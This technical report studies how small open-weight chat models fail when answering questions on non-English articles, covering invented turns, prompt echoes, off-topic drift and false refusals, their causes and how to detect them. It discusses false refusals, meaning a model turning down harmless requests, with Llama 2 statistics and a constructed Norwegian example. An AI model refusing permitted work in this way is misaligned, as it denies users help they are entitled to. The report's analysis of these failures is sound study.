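# Confabulation and prompt echoing in small open-weight chat models answering questions in languages other than English

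## The task and the four ways models fail at it

A language model produces text by continuing the text it receives. A chat model is a language model trained further to answer users' messages, and an open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. In this report, "small" means having up to about 10 billion parameters. Open-weight chat models of this size run on a good home computer, so they appeal to people who want to ask questions about a document without sending it to a company's servers.

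When the document is not in English, some of these models return text that is not an answer, right or wrong. They invent further questions and answer those too, copy out the prompt (the text the user gave them), refuse a harmless request, or change the subject. Few studies test small chat models on a supplied article in a language other than English, using a prompt without worked examples, so much of the evidence comes from similar settings, such as English exams, quiz questions with no article, and larger models.

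### A constructed example

The example below is constructed: no newspaper printed the article, and no model wrote the outputs.

> Kommunen stenger Strandveien i Bodø fra mandag. Arbeiderne skal sprenge bort en løs fjellhylle over veien. Veien åpner igjen på fredag.

In English, the article reads, "The municipality is closing Strandveien in Bodø from Monday. Workers will blast away a loose rock ledge above the road. The road reopens on Friday." The prompt consists of an instruction ("Svar på spørsmålet ut fra artikkelen", "Answer the question from the article"), the article, and the question "Når åpner veien igjen?" ("When does the road reopen?"). The correct answer is "På fredag" ("On Friday"). The task is zero-shot because the prompt contains no worked examples. A few-shot prompt would first show other articles with their questions and answers.

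| Failure | Constructed output | In English |
|---|---|---|
| Invented turns | På fredag. Hvor mange arbeidere er med? Tolv. | On Friday. How many workers are taking part? Twelve. |
| Prompt echo | Svar på spørsmålet ut fra artikkelen. Når åpner veien igjen? | Answer the question from the article. When does the road reopen? |
| False refusal | Beklager, jeg kan ikke hjelpe med sprengstoff. | Sorry, I can't help with explosives. |
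| Off-topic drift | Norsk laks er populær i mange land og smaker godt med poteter. | Norwegian salmon is popular in many countries and tastes good with potatoes. |

For *NLEBench+NorGLM* (2023), a set of Norwegian tests, three students wrote questions and answers about news articles they were given, using suggestions from GPT-4 that they had to verify. Prompts often contain labels too. The Norwegian quiz prompts in *Small Languages, Big Models* (2024), which don't include an article, put "Spørsmål" (question) before the question and "Svar" (answer) before the space for the answer. A new "question" label in the output can be the first sign that the model has begun another exchange.

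### What an observer can see

Invented turns are further questions, usually with answers, that the model writes after its own answer or in place of it. In the example, the user did not ask how many workers there were, and the number is not in the article. *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025) reports a real case in a test of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 on American bar exam questions, which were in English and came without an article. Llama 2 would answer the question, then write a new one with answer options, and continue until it reached the output limit. The researchers could usually remove the extra text with a script because it generally began with the same label.

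A prompt echo is output that copies the instruction, the question or the system prompt (standing instructions placed ahead of the conversation) instead of answering. In *Do Large Language Models Know about Facts?* (2023), the older model OPT only repeated the question until it ran out of room. In the bar exam study, Llama 3 repeated the prompt's description of the answer format before answering. The copied text contained the words the script used to find the answer, so the script often failed. Larger models can copy too. *Beyond the Assistant Turn* (2026) had models write the user's next message, and the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 restated the earlier prompt in 78.5% of its attempts, at least once character for character. The task is unusual, and the figure doesn't show how often Qwen3.5 echoes when asked to answer a question.

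*Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) defines a false refusal as one in which the model turns down a legitimate request because of an irrelevant safety concern. The definition excludes refusals based on a real limit, such as a date beyond the model's training data. Similarly, if a supplied article lacked the reopening date, a model would be correct to say so. *M2QA* (2024), a multilingual test with supplied passages, instructs models to write "unanswerable" in such cases. The article in our example does contain the date, so the refusal in the table is false. The verb "sprenge" (to blast) probably triggered it, much as the word "bomb" sometimes led Llama 2's chat version to refuse harmless prompts. In English-language tests, *Llama 2* found false refusals in only about 0.05% of ordinary prompts, but far more often in a set of 210 prompts chosen to look dangerous. *MultiLoKo* (2025),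 a question benchmark in 31 languages with no supplied text, also lists false refusals among the faults of chat models.

Off-topic drift is fluent output that concerns neither the question nor the supplied text. The sentence about salmon is good Norwegian and would look fine on its own. Drift can also be computer code. *In-context Learning vs. Instruction Tuning* (2025) reports small models that wrote code in reply to requests that had nothing to do with it.

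A single response can contain more than one of these failures. The output "When does the road reopen? On Friday. How many workers are taking part? Twelve." would contain an echo, a correct answer and an invented turn, in that order. A refusal in English to a Norwegian question is also a wrong-language reply, meaning an answer in a language other than the one requested. Giving each response a single label hides this overlap. *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs* (Manev, 2026), which studied factual questions in six languages without an accompanying article, gave each response one main category (refusal, irrelevant text, incorrect fact, or correct with or without violations) and tagged extra text and wrong language separately. Under those rules, "På fredag" ("On Friday") followed by an invented question would presumably count as correct with a violation, though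 someone reading the raw text might judge it more harshly.

### Wrong answers, false facts and wordiness

If the model had written "På mandag" ("On Monday"), that would be an ordinary wrong answer, one that addresses the question and draws on the article but picks the wrong day. If it had written "På fredag. Bodø er hovedstaden i Norge" ("On Friday. Bodø is the capital of Norway"), the answer would agree with the article, but the added sentence would be false, since the capital is Oslo. A reader needs the article to catch the wrong day and some knowledge of geography to catch the wrong capital, but can usually spot an echo or an unrequested question from the prompt and the output alone.

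*HAD* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) makes a related distinction between faithfulness errors, where output departs from the instruction or the supplied text or contradicts itself, and factuality errors, where it departs from real-world facts. It divides these into eleven types. The salmon sentence would probably count as "task type inconsistency", and the twelve workers as "baseless information", meaning content the supplied text does not support. False refusal has no obvious place in the list, which covers errors that appear credible.

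Some evidence suggests that the distinction matters. *A Comparative Analysis of Conversational Large Language Models in Knowledge-Based Text Generation* (2024) had models turn structured facts into English sentences, then sorted the outputs by hand, separating "off-prompt" text from inaccurate text. Adding worked examples to the prompt eliminated off-prompt outputs in every model, but the relative share of inaccurate ones rose. The simplest explanation is that once the models attempted the task, they had more chances to get it wrong. A single error rate would not have shown that the two kinds of error changed in opposite directions.

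Wordiness is a separate problem. In *M2QA*, the Llama models tended to wrap short answers in phrases such as "Based on the passage", and Llama 2 did this more than Llama 3. In *MultiLoKo*, chat models answering in Japanese often added the copula "desu" to a bare name or number. Both habits can make a correct answer fail a strict comparison with the reference answer, even though a reader would still understand it.

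### "Confabulation" and "hallucination"

Researchers have not settled on a term for these failures. *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* uses "hallucinations" for invented questions, repeated prompt text and endless repetition. In *Confabulation*, Sui, Duede and colleagues (2024) explain that some writers prefer "confabulation" because "hallucination" suggests that a model perceives things and is less considerate towards people with mental illness, and because healthy people also fill gaps in memory with invented detail. They add that many papers use the two words interchangeably.

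Researchers who have tried to define "confabulation" more strictly have reached nearly opposite definitions. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* limits the word to claims that are wrong and arbitrary, meaning that the answer changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed. Its example is a drug question that a model sometimes gets right and sometimes wrong under identical instructions. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) put a question to a model in several equivalent wordings and settings, and call an error a confabulation only if no version brings out the right answer and the model never expresses doubt. If any version does bring out the right answer, they call the error a "semantic illusion", so the drug question would be a semantic illusion rather than a confabulation. They also audited the papers with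 "hallucination" in their titles at five major conferences and found that only 35% defined the term as a confident or plausible error.

Neither strict sense fits invented turns, because both assume that somebody asked a question with a right answer. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), from the US standards institute, has a broader definition that fits better. It counts both confident falsehoods and outputs that "diverge from the prompts or other input" as confabulation. Read literally, that includes the salmon sentence and perhaps the refusal, which makes it slightly too broad. For this task, it is more useful to define confabulation as invented content that appears as part of the exchange or as if it came from the supplied text. This definition includes invented turns but excludes refusals and echoes, which invent nothing. It includes drift only if the output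 attributes its material to the article, for instance with "According to the article, Norwegian salmon is popular".

### What makes a model a chat model

Training begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) across a huge body of text. This produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Given a question, it may write an answer or more questions, because its training text includes lists of questions such as exam papers.

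Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Touvron and colleagues pretrained Llama 2 on 2 trillion tokens, then made it a chat model by fine-tuning it first on prompts with good responses and then on people's preferences between responses. Chat-trained or not, all such models "continue a sequence of tokens", according to *Chat templates*, a guide from Hugging Face, the company that hosts many open-weight models.

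The chat template lets a chat model distinguish between speakers, using a fixed set of markers that show where each turn begins and ends. Software adds the markers to the user's message before the model receives it. Hugging Face warns that even two chat models built from the same base may expect different markers. Google's *Gemma formatting and system instructions* lists markers for the user, the model, and the start and end of a turn in its Gemma family of small models. *Gemma 4 提示格式*, Google's Chinese-language guide to the prompt format of the newer Gemma 4, gives different strings for the start and end of a turn, so a prompt written by hand for an earlier Gemma may not suit Gemma 4.

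A chat model produces an end-of-turn token when its answer is finished, and the software running the model stops generating text when it detects that token. If the token never appears, the model keeps writing until it reaches the length limit. Both the model and the software contribute to this failure.

Chat training seems to help small models a good deal. *In-context Learning vs. Instruction Tuning* reports that, given general instructions and no examples, Llama 3.2 1B without instruction tuning failed to stop or wrote unrelated code in 23.75% of responses, and EuroLLM-1.7B without it did so in 37.00%. The instruction-tuned versions did so less often. In *MultiLoKo*, base models were much better than chat models at giving only the short answer requested, but the base models' prompts included five worked examples. Such examples can show a base model what an answer looks like and where it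 ends.

### Why the language may matter

A typical model learns mostly from English text. Llama 2 is now several generations old, but it is still a useful example because Touvron and colleagues published the share of each language in its pretraining data. English made up 89.70%, and "unknown", which includes program code, made up 8.38%. The 26 other languages listed made up less than 2% together, including German at 0.17%, Swedish at 0.15%, Spanish at 0.13% and Norwegian at 0.03%. There was roughly 3,000 times as much English as Norwegian. Touvron and colleagues cautioned that the model might not be suitable for use in languages other than English.

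Greek and Hindi are not in that list, which stops at 0.005%. Llama 2 7B also did badly in both languages in *Turning English-centric LLMs Into Polyglots* (2023), which tested a small model with chat-style tuning on a task close to the one here, answering questions in several languages from a supplied passage. The Greek and Hindi scores stayed low even as more languages were added to the fine-tuning data, which the study attributes to lack of exposure in pretraining. Low scores can reflect long-winded answers as well as wrong ones, so they are not a count of the four failures. The study notes that conversational models tend to reply at length where the test calls for a word or two.

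English also dominates later stages of development, which could affect refusals in particular. When Touvron and colleagues collected safety-training prompts designed to provoke unsafe output, their annotators could use several tricks, including writing in a language other than English. A model trained on such data might learn to treat an unfamiliar language as a warning sign in itself. This is speculation, and English-only testing could not have confirmed it or ruled it out.

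Another difficulty is how words are split into tokens. A tokenizer splits text using a fixed vocabulary of pieces (32,000 for Llama 2), which is usually built so that frequent strings get a piece of their own. If the vocabulary was built from mostly English text, a common English word will often be a single token, while a Norwegian compound like "fjellhylle" (rock ledge) may break into several. An article in Norwegian then takes up more of the prompt than the same article in English, and an answer takes more steps to write, each of them a prediction that can go wrong. *Evaluating Compact LLMs for Zero-Shot Iberian Language Tasks on End-User Devices* (Couto Seller, Sanz Torres and colleagues, 2025) names both tokenization and imbalanced training data as difficulties for multilingual models. It is hard to say how much tokenization contributes to these four failures, as opposed to plain wrong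 answers.

Newer small models cover more languages. Salamandra 7B, which the Barcelona Supercomputing Center developed and Couto Seller and colleagues date to 2025, was trained on code and text in 35 European languages, though some of those languages may have had very little text. Performance also still varies between languages. In the same zero-shot tests, Qwen2.5-7B and Ministral-8B handled questions on short passages reasonably well in Catalan, Galician, Portuguese and Spanish, but did much worse in Basque. Those questions were multiple-choice, so the scores don't show whether the models would have answered wrongly or not at all if they had been writing freely in Basque.

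## Why a model keeps writing or copies the prompt

A chat model that doesn't produce its end-of-turn token keeps writing, often with another question. Prompt echoes probably result more from how models reuse text they have received.

### How an answer ends

The model processes the whole prompt and gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and a formula converts the scores into probabilities. The software picks one token, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. Greedy decoding, the simplest method, always picks the most probable token. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, usually after excluding the least likely tokens.

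After a few rounds the text ends with "På fredag." The answer is complete, but the model again assigns probabilities to the end-of-turn token, a line break, the word "Veien", and thousands of other tokens. *The Illusion of Friendship* (2026), a paper on the ethics of generative AI, describes the end token as "just another candidate token". This token becomes likely after text that resembles the end of an answer, because that is where it appears in the training examples.

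The method of picking the next token can strongly affect whether the answer ends. Suppose the end-of-turn token has a probability of 45% and a line break has 50%. Sampling would end the answer there in 45% of runs, while greedy decoding never would, because it always picks the most likely token. If the two probabilities were swapped, greedy decoding would always stop there. A small change in wording or a change of language could therefore cause a model that reliably stopped to keep writing instead.

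### Why one question leads to another

Many prompts look like part of an exercise sheet, and a base model tends to continue them as one. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, includes the prompts used for its automatic tests. For example, the prompt for QuAC, a set of English questions about a passage, opens with an instruction to answer from the paragraph, or to reply "I don't know" if it doesn't contain enough information. A title and the paragraph follow, then a variable number of questions and answers labelled "Q:" and "A:". The prompt ends with a final question and an "A:" with nothing after it.

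If the Bodø article were in this layout, the model would write "På fredag" after the last "A:". Each earlier answer is followed by a new line and another "Q:", so a question about the number of workers would fit the pattern well. Even a single question and answer might be enough, since the labels suggest a list. Chat training is supposed to override this. *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (Hewitt, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes the intuition that such training teaches a model to treat a request as an instruction, "not a pattern to be continued". In the paper's example, a model asked for a tiramisu recipe should not go on to write a request for a cake recipe.

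Ouyang and colleagues tested InstructGPT with greedy decoding and cut every output at the first line break before scoring it. This is a reasonable way to check whether an answer is right, but it hides whether the model would have stopped on its own or gone on to invent a question on a new line. If the model copies the prompt's question on the first line, that echo remains in the scored output.

In *From Loops to Oops*, Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues (2024) asked models in English for lists of facts and short biographies, without supplying a text or cutting the output short. The models frequently kept writing after they had completed the request. Some outputs changed the topic, for instance by starting a new list or biography, and others continued until they used up the token budget. Starting a new list after finishing one seems similar to inventing a new question after answering one. Chat-trained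 versions were more likely than base models to produce the end token, although chat training sometimes made the format worse instead.

### How much text a weak tendency to stop produces

If a model stops with probability *p* after each complete answer, and otherwise writes another question and answer, it invents *E* = (1 − *p*)/*p* pairs on average. This is because with probability 1 − *p* it writes one pair and then, on average, *E* more, so *E* = (1 − *p*)(1 + *E*).

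| Chance of stopping after each answer (*p*) | Responses with at least one invented pair | Average invented pairs, no length limit | Average with room for only five | Responses that use all five places |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 5% | 0.05 | 0.05 | almost none |
| 0.5 | 50% | 1 | 0.97 | 3% |
| 0.2 | 80% | 4 | 2.7 | 33% |

A length limit cuts off the text, often in the middle of a sentence, without making the model more likely to stop on its own. This makes a model that often fails to stop look somewhat better than it is. With *p* at 0.2, a limit that leaves room for five invented pairs lowers the average number from 4 to 2.7, but 80% of responses still contain at least one. A very tight limit would remove nearly all the invented text but could also cut off correct answers. That risk is greater in a language whose words split into more tokens, because the same limit allows fewer words.

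The formula treats *p* as constant, but it may well fall after the first invented pair, because the text now looks more like a list of questions. Suppose *p* is 0.95 after the real answer and 0.2 from then on. The average becomes 0.05 × (1 + 4) = 0.25, nearly five times the figure in the first row. Still, 95% of responses would contain no invented pair, while the rest would contain five on average. With greedy decoding, the same prompt normally gives the same output, so *p* is better understood as the share of prompts after which the model stops.

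### Evidence that stopping is a separate skill

A model can give the right answer and then fail to stop. Li, Yuan and Xu (2026), in *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement*, pretrained a model on another 200 billion tokens. Its scores rose on fifteen of sixteen benchmarks, but its score on BBH, a set of hard reasoning tasks, fell from 47.27 to 25.14. They read the outputs and found that the model frequently gave the correct answer and then kept writing, while the scoring program mostly required an exact match.

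The cause was a mistake in the training code. Training adjusts a model to reduce its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts each token, and the code had left the end token out of the loss. When Li and colleagues included the end token, with the same training data, the BBH score rose to 66.44. This was continued pretraining rather than chat training, and the test supplied no article, but the same mistake could happen when someone fine-tunes a chat model.

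Hewitt and colleagues combined the token probabilities of the Llama 2 7B base model with those from three handwritten rules, without training the model. One rule made stopping more likely by steadily raising the score of the end token as the response grew, one changed the probabilities of 15 particular tokens, and one penalised tokens that the response had already used. A judge model then compared the responses with those of an instruction-tuned version of the same model. The plain base model won 2.4% of the comparisons, and with all three rules it won 24.4%. Removing the end-token rule lowered that figure to 10.4%, compared with 14.3% for removing the penalty on reuse and 16.3% for removing the 15 token changes. The judge rated general quality on English requests, so these figures don't measure how often the model invented turns. They do suggest that much of a base model's weakness as a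 chatbot comes from failing to stop.

Recent chat models still sometimes fail in this way. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) describes a 20,003-token response from Nvidia's Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 to a string that looked like corrupted text, with no question attached. The model wrote that it should ask for clarification, began analysing the string instead, and continued for another 19,498 tokens until it reached the cap. A Qwen3.5 model in the same study drafted a simple request for clarification, labelled it as the final answer, and then repeatedly returned to the same closing sequence. Neither case is typical, because the study was designed to find extreme outputs and users rarely send garbled strings. Both models had evidently reached a suitable reply but kept generating text, though neither invented a user's question.

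### How models copy

Models copy partly through attention heads, components that let the model use information from earlier in the text when predicting the next token. Those called induction heads continue sequences that have appeared before. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a text that mentions Michael Jordan and later says "Michael" again. An early head has already labeled "Jordan" as coming after "Michael". At the second "Michael", the induction head uses this label to locate "Jordan" and makes it more likely to come next.

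*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, explains that the later head can't do this without the earlier one. Disabling induction heads in small models built only from attention layers damages their ability to learn from patterns in the prompt. The review adds that the mechanism is more complex in larger models.

A model has to copy to answer from an article. In the Bodø example, the answer "På fredag" is in the article almost word for word. But the prompt also contains the question, so if the output happens to begin with "Når åpner", an induction head would make the next words of the question, "veien igjen?", more likely. A false start of a word or two may therefore be enough to cause an echo. The same mechanism could help produce invented turns, since a line break after an answer was previously followed by "Q:". This explanation is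 plausible for both failures, but the experiments on induction heads did not examine chat models that were echoing a prompt.

Copying also makes further copying more likely. In *Learning to Break the Loop*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) took 1,000 sentences from each of three sources, repeated each sentence 100 times, and measured how the probability of its tokens changed in a 750-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia text. More than 90% of tokens were more probable the second time a sentence appeared than the first, even when the "sentence" was a random string of tokens. The probability kept rising with each further copy until it levelled off. In the human-written text, only 0.02% of sentences repeated the one before.

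Greedy decoding makes such loops more likely. Xu and colleagues found that repetition raises a sentence's probability most when its initial probability is high, and greedy decoding tends to produce such sentences. The model can then be stuck until it reaches the token limit, according to *Solving LLM Repetition Problem in Production* (2025). *Penalty Decoding* (2023) also found a strong self-reinforcing effect with greedy decoding and a weaker one with sampling. In tests by Ivgi and colleagues, however, sampling reduced repetition but led to more invented facts, which are harder for a reader to spot.

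Models seem to fall into loops in more than one way. In *Repetitions are not all alike*, Mahaut and Franzon (2025) prompted Pythia base models of up to 6.9 billion parameters with the first 50 characters of 16,000 sentences. With greedy decoding, 82% of the prompts led to repetition. They compared these natural loops with loops they provoked by putting the same sequence in the prompt twice. In the natural loops, many attention heads each contributed a little, while in the provoked loops a few heads did most of the copying and some worked against it. Two heads took part in both, but in the natural loops they became fully active only after about two repetitions, so what keeps a loop going can apparently differ from what started it.

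This is the best available evidence that *p* falls once a model has begun inventing turns, but it is indirect. The loops repeated identical text, while invented questions usually differ and share only their labels and layout. The 82% figure also comes from base models continuing sentence fragments, so we shouldn't expect a similar figure from a chat model given a clear question.

Smaller models may be more prone to copying. Ivgi and colleagues asked models for more facts than exist, such as 25 colours in the Olympic rings. In the Pythia family, the smaller models tended to repeat facts they had already listed, while the larger models made up new ones. The researchers see both behaviours as fallbacks for a model that lacks the knowledge to continue. If a poor grasp of Norwegian has the same effect as missing facts, a small model would repeat itself more in Norwegian than in English, but this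 is a guess, since their questions were in English.

### Whether to train on the prompt

Each example in chat training consists of a prompt and a response, and developers have to decide which tokens count towards the loss. The usual advice is to count only the response. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says that counting the prompt wastes training effort and can lead a model to memorise prompts instead of learning to respond to them. The Arabic model Jais-chat and the Polish model Bielik, both with a little over 10 billion parameters, were trained this way. *Jais and Jais-chat* (2023) says that leaving out the prompt keeps the training from penalising short responses. The *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* (2025) says that the developers excluded users' instructions and control tokens. Developers who exclude control tokens still have to count the one that ends the response, or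 they will repeat the mistake that Li and colleagues found.

Leaving prompts out of the loss during chat training may reduce echoes and invented turns, since the model doesn't practise writing users' questions, but it doesn't undo pretraining, which has already taught the model to write them. Huerta-Enochian and Ko (2024), in *Instruction Fine-Tuning*, similarly expected that training on prompts would mostly help a model to generate instructions. OpenAI's fine-tuning service used to give prompt tokens a weight of 0.01 by default, and its documentation warned against "over-prioritizing learning the prompt" when prompts were very long. OpenAI removed the setting in January 2024.

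Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, tested the usual advice by giving prompt and response tokens separate weights, λp and λr:

loss = −(λp × total log-probability of prompt tokens + λr × total log-probability of response tokens) ÷ number of tokens with a non-zero weight

The usual method sets λp to 0 and λr to 1, while pretraining in effect sets both to 1. The researchers trained five base models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on three datasets with many combinations of weights, producing 525 models. By average score on five benchmarks, the usual method was not the best choice for any of the 15 pairings of model and dataset, and setting both weights to 1 was best for only one. The best weights improved on the usual method by about 6.55% on average.

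That result is only weak support for training on prompts, because some of the improvement came from lowering the weight on responses. The best prompt weight was above zero in 43 of the 75 combinations of model, dataset and benchmark, and zero in the other 32. Chatterjee and colleagues also measured how probable the prompts became. The usual method made them less probable than they had been in the base model, while the best weighting made them more probable in the Llama and Gemma models. A model can be good at predicting a user's message without being inclined to write one after its own answer, so this increase does not by itself show that the models would invent more user turns.

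Including the prompt in the training loss seems most useful when prompts are long and answers are short, as in questions about an article. Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions*, included all the instruction text except the template markers, and found the largest gains with such data or with few training examples. Their results for Llama 2 7B give reason for caution in other languages. The average score on multilingual tasks was lower with their method for six of seven training datasets, by 1.3 points or less in five and by 5.3 in the sixth. Huerta-Enochian and Ko also found a benefit only for short responses, with an estimated best prompt weight of about 0.24, and found no clear relationship between weight and performance when responses were long.

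There is little evidence from training in other languages. *Improving Multilingual Math Reasoning for African Languages* (2025) compared the two methods on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with 30,000 synthetic examples. The average score was 38.7 when training excluded the prompts and 39.4 when it counted them. Leaving English and French out of the average lowered the scores to 29.7 and 31.8.

*ufakzeka-1* (Teke, September 2026) describes a Turkish chat model with 151 million parameters, trained with a weight of 0.2 on prompt tokens, and cites the findings of Chatterjee and colleagues for that choice. In a hand test of 50 turns, rated by an AI assistant, 14 were bad. Teke traced all 14 to a list of known limits, such as invented facts and lost arithmetic, which doesn't include echoes or invented turns. The test is small, but it suggests that a modest weight on prompts doesn't make these two failures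 very common. Three training runs that differed only in random seed scored 75.2, 80.2 and 81.2 for helpfulness, which is a reason to be careful with small differences like those in the African study.

The benchmarks in this dispute score answers but don't count echoes or invented turns, so both sides could be right. Training on prompts might improve a model's answers and also make it more likely to write the user's next question.

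### Template errors, stop tokens and what users report

A chat model learns to produce its end-of-turn token within a particular template. If the prompt uses other markers, or none, it looks less like the chat training examples and more like ordinary text to continue. Generation can also continue past the end-of-turn token if that token isn't on the software's list of tokens or strings to stop at. The user usually speaks next in a training conversation, so the model will naturally write the user's next message.

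Many complaints on developer forums fit one of these descriptions. People post when something goes wrong, so we can't use their posts to estimate how often these problems occur, and the posts rarely include enough detail for someone else to reproduce the problem. But they do include raw output, and a fix that works can help identify the cause.

The clearest case is *How to stop Llama from generating follow-up questions and excessive conversation*, a Hugging Face thread. The first user was supplying retrieved text through LangChain, a programming library, using a prompt with a system message and a human message. The user instructed the model to answer from the context in at most three sentences, but it kept asking and answering its own questions. Someone asked whether it was a base model, since base models usually behave like this. A user then reported that switching from the base version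 of Llama 3 8B to the Instruct version solved the problem. This is what one would expect, although nobody ran a controlled comparison.

Chat models can also keep writing past their answer. In the thread *Model keeps generating multiple rounds of conversation*, a user greeted Falcon-7B-Instruct and received several rounds of conversation about maths homework, with "User" and "Assistant" labels. Another user had tried various end tokens and prompts, with little success. A third had got their best results with the special question and answer tokens listed in the model's tokenizer file, and suggested using those. A fourth tried this and still got invented questions. No one in the thread established whether the model, the template or the stopping rule caused the problem.

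myke11j, in *Model used as RAG generates questions with answer instead of just answer*, was using Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to answer from retrieved data in 12 pieces. The system prompt told it not to add questions after the answer, but it did so anyway, and between the invented turns it wrote garbled bracketed markers for the user and the instruction. Llama 3.1 doesn't use markers of that kind. A code sample in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* shows that it marks each turn with a header naming the speaker. myke11j had used the same configuration with Mistral models, which do put instructions in brackets, and they had stopped properly. The likeliest explanation is that Llama 3.1 received a prompt in another model's format and imitated it, but nobody in the thread confirmed this. A second user had a different complaint, that the model always began by repeating the question, even though the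 prompt told it not to. That is a prompt echo, and the thread offers no cause or cure for it.

Another thread, *Model gives itself instructions and keeps going and going and going?*, involves a task similar to answering from an article, though the article was in English and the user wanted a headline. The user gave Llama-2-7B-32K-Instruct an article about vanadium in water pipes, inside bracketed instruction markers. The model wrote a usable headline, then a new instruction block requesting an "elevator pitch" about the same research, then the pitch. Next it invented an instruction containing a new article, about bacteria that cause tooth decay. The output broke off partway through a recommendation of that article.

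The proposed fix was to make the opening instruction marker a stop sequence, a string at which the software ends the output. The original user had already moved to another model and never tried it. Someone else with the same problem wrote that no stop sequence made any difference. If so, the problem in that case was probably in the software, because a stop sequence that matches the output should end it whatever the model does. A working stop sequence would still only hide the model's tendency to continue, not remove it.

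Much larger models have similar problems, so small size can't be the whole cause. In *The generated response cannot stop*, shaohuay reported that DBRX, a conversational model from Databricks, filled its output with nonsense up to the token limit when prompts were long. A Databricks developer asked whether the user had applied the chat template, and the thread ends without a reply. *Geimni 2.0 Pro Experimental Generating next User Prompt* describes a similar problem in Google's closed model, where a template error by the user seems less likely because the interface normally handles the formatting. The model answered questions in a multilingual test, then wrote the user's next message, including an invented document. In a Spanish grammar exercise, it added a message congratulating itself on its answers. The user speculated that Google had trained it on too many long conversations about supplied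 documents. Another user found that telling the model not to simulate the user's prompts helped somewhat.

The Gemini test doesn't show that the language mattered, because the user didn't run the same questions in English. *Repetitive Answers From Fine-Tuned LLM* doesn't show it either, because nobody tried the same training on English data. In it, a user had fine-tuned the base version of Llama 3.2 1B on Turkish instructions. Each training example had labelled sections for the instruction, input and response, followed by an end token, but the model sometimes repeated itself. The user had seen the same problem with Llama 3 8B and several Gemma models, and suspected a mistake of their own or a fault in the dataset. Others suggested more training steps and a penalty on repeated tokens.

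## How the failures are detected and scored

The forum users in the threads above found these failures by reading a few outputs. A study with thousands of responses needs rules that a program can apply and people to check a sample of the results. The rules and scores it uses can determine whether the failures appear in its findings.

### A rule for each failure

| Failure | Rule | Common mistake |
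|---|---|---|
| Invented turns | After the first answer, look for a question label, a speaker label or a question mark | Flags a polite offer of more help |
| Prompt echo | Count the output's three-word sequences that also occur in the instruction, question or system prompt | Flags an answer that restates the question first |
| False refusal | Look for refusal phrases in the target language and in English, then check the request and the article | Misses refusals in unexpected wording |
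| Wrong-language reply | Run a language identification program on each line | Confuses related languages in short answers |
| Off-topic drift | Ask a person or a model whether the output concerns the question or the article | Depends on how well the judge knows the language |

To detect invented turns, a program can treat the first sentence or line as the answer and search the rest for "Spørsmål:", "Question:", a marker for the user's turn, or a question mark. These search terms have to suit the language. Arabic has its own question mark, the Greek one looks like a semicolon, and Thai usually has none. The rule will also flag "Vil du vite mer?" ("Would you like to know more?"), which is addressed to the user and is not an invented turn. Counting only questions that the model then answers would avoid this, but would miss an invented question if the length limit cut off the text before the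 answer.

Matching sequences of words detects echoes better than matching single words. "Veien åpner igjen på fredag" ("The road reopens on Friday") is a good answer to "Når åpner veien igjen?", and three of its five words are in the question, but the two share no three-word sequence because the word order differs. The echo in the constructed example repeats the six-word instruction and the four-word question. Six of its eight three-word sequences match the prompt, and the other two span the join between the sentences.

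The comparison must leave out the article. The correct answer, "På fredag", appears there word for word, so a program that compared outputs with the whole prompt would flag it as an echo. Overlap with the article is usually a good sign, and Adlakha, BehnamGhader and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Correctness and Faithfulness of Instruction-Following Models for Question Answering*, use it to measure whether an answer keeps to the supplied text. Their K-Precision is the share of output words that also occur in the passage. On 544 English responses, its correlation with people's judgments was 0.50, close to the 0.55 for GPT-4 as a judge. A version that also required the output to cover the passage had a slightly negative correlation, since a good short answer covers very little of it. The researchers note that a model could get a perfect K-Precision by copying the entire passage, so such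 copying needs a separate check, such as one on length.

Refusal phrases are easy to search for, but they don't show whether the model was right to decline. Adlakha and colleagues told models to reply "I don't know" if the passages lacked the answer, then counted that phrase and its synonyms. On Natural Questions, a set of English search queries, the chat version of Llama 2 7B correctly declined 97.8% of the time when the passage was irrelevant, but it also declined 57.8% of the time when the passage contained the answer. Someone has to check the passage to tell these cases apart. The mistaken replies also aren't false refusals in the strict sense, because no safety concern was involved. A study therefore needs one list of phrases for safety refusals and another for "the article doesn't say", each in the target language and in English.

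For wrong-language replies, Marchisio and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs*, use fastText, a small program that identifies languages much more cheaply than a large model could. They define two rates:

line-level pass rate = responses with every line in the right language ÷ all responses

word-level pass rate = responses with no stray foreign word ÷ responses that passed the line test

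Suppose 20 of 100 responses contain an English line, and 8 of the other 80 contain a single English word. The line-level rate is 80%, and the word-level rate, which covers only those 80 responses, is 90%, although only 72 responses are entirely in the right language. *TLPO* (2026) also uses the name "word pass rate", but for the share of all words written in the target language's characters, so its figures aren't comparable with the word-level rate above. *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models* (2025) reports the share of correct lines alongside the line-level pass rate, which distinguishes a reply with one English line from a reply entirely in English.

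A check on characters can find an English word in a Greek or Hindi reply, but it would miss "road" in a Norwegian one, because Norwegian uses the same letters. The phrase "på fredag" ("on Friday") is correct in Norwegian, Danish and Swedish, so no program could identify which of the three the model was writing. It is safer to run language identification only on longer replies and to accept short answers that match the article.

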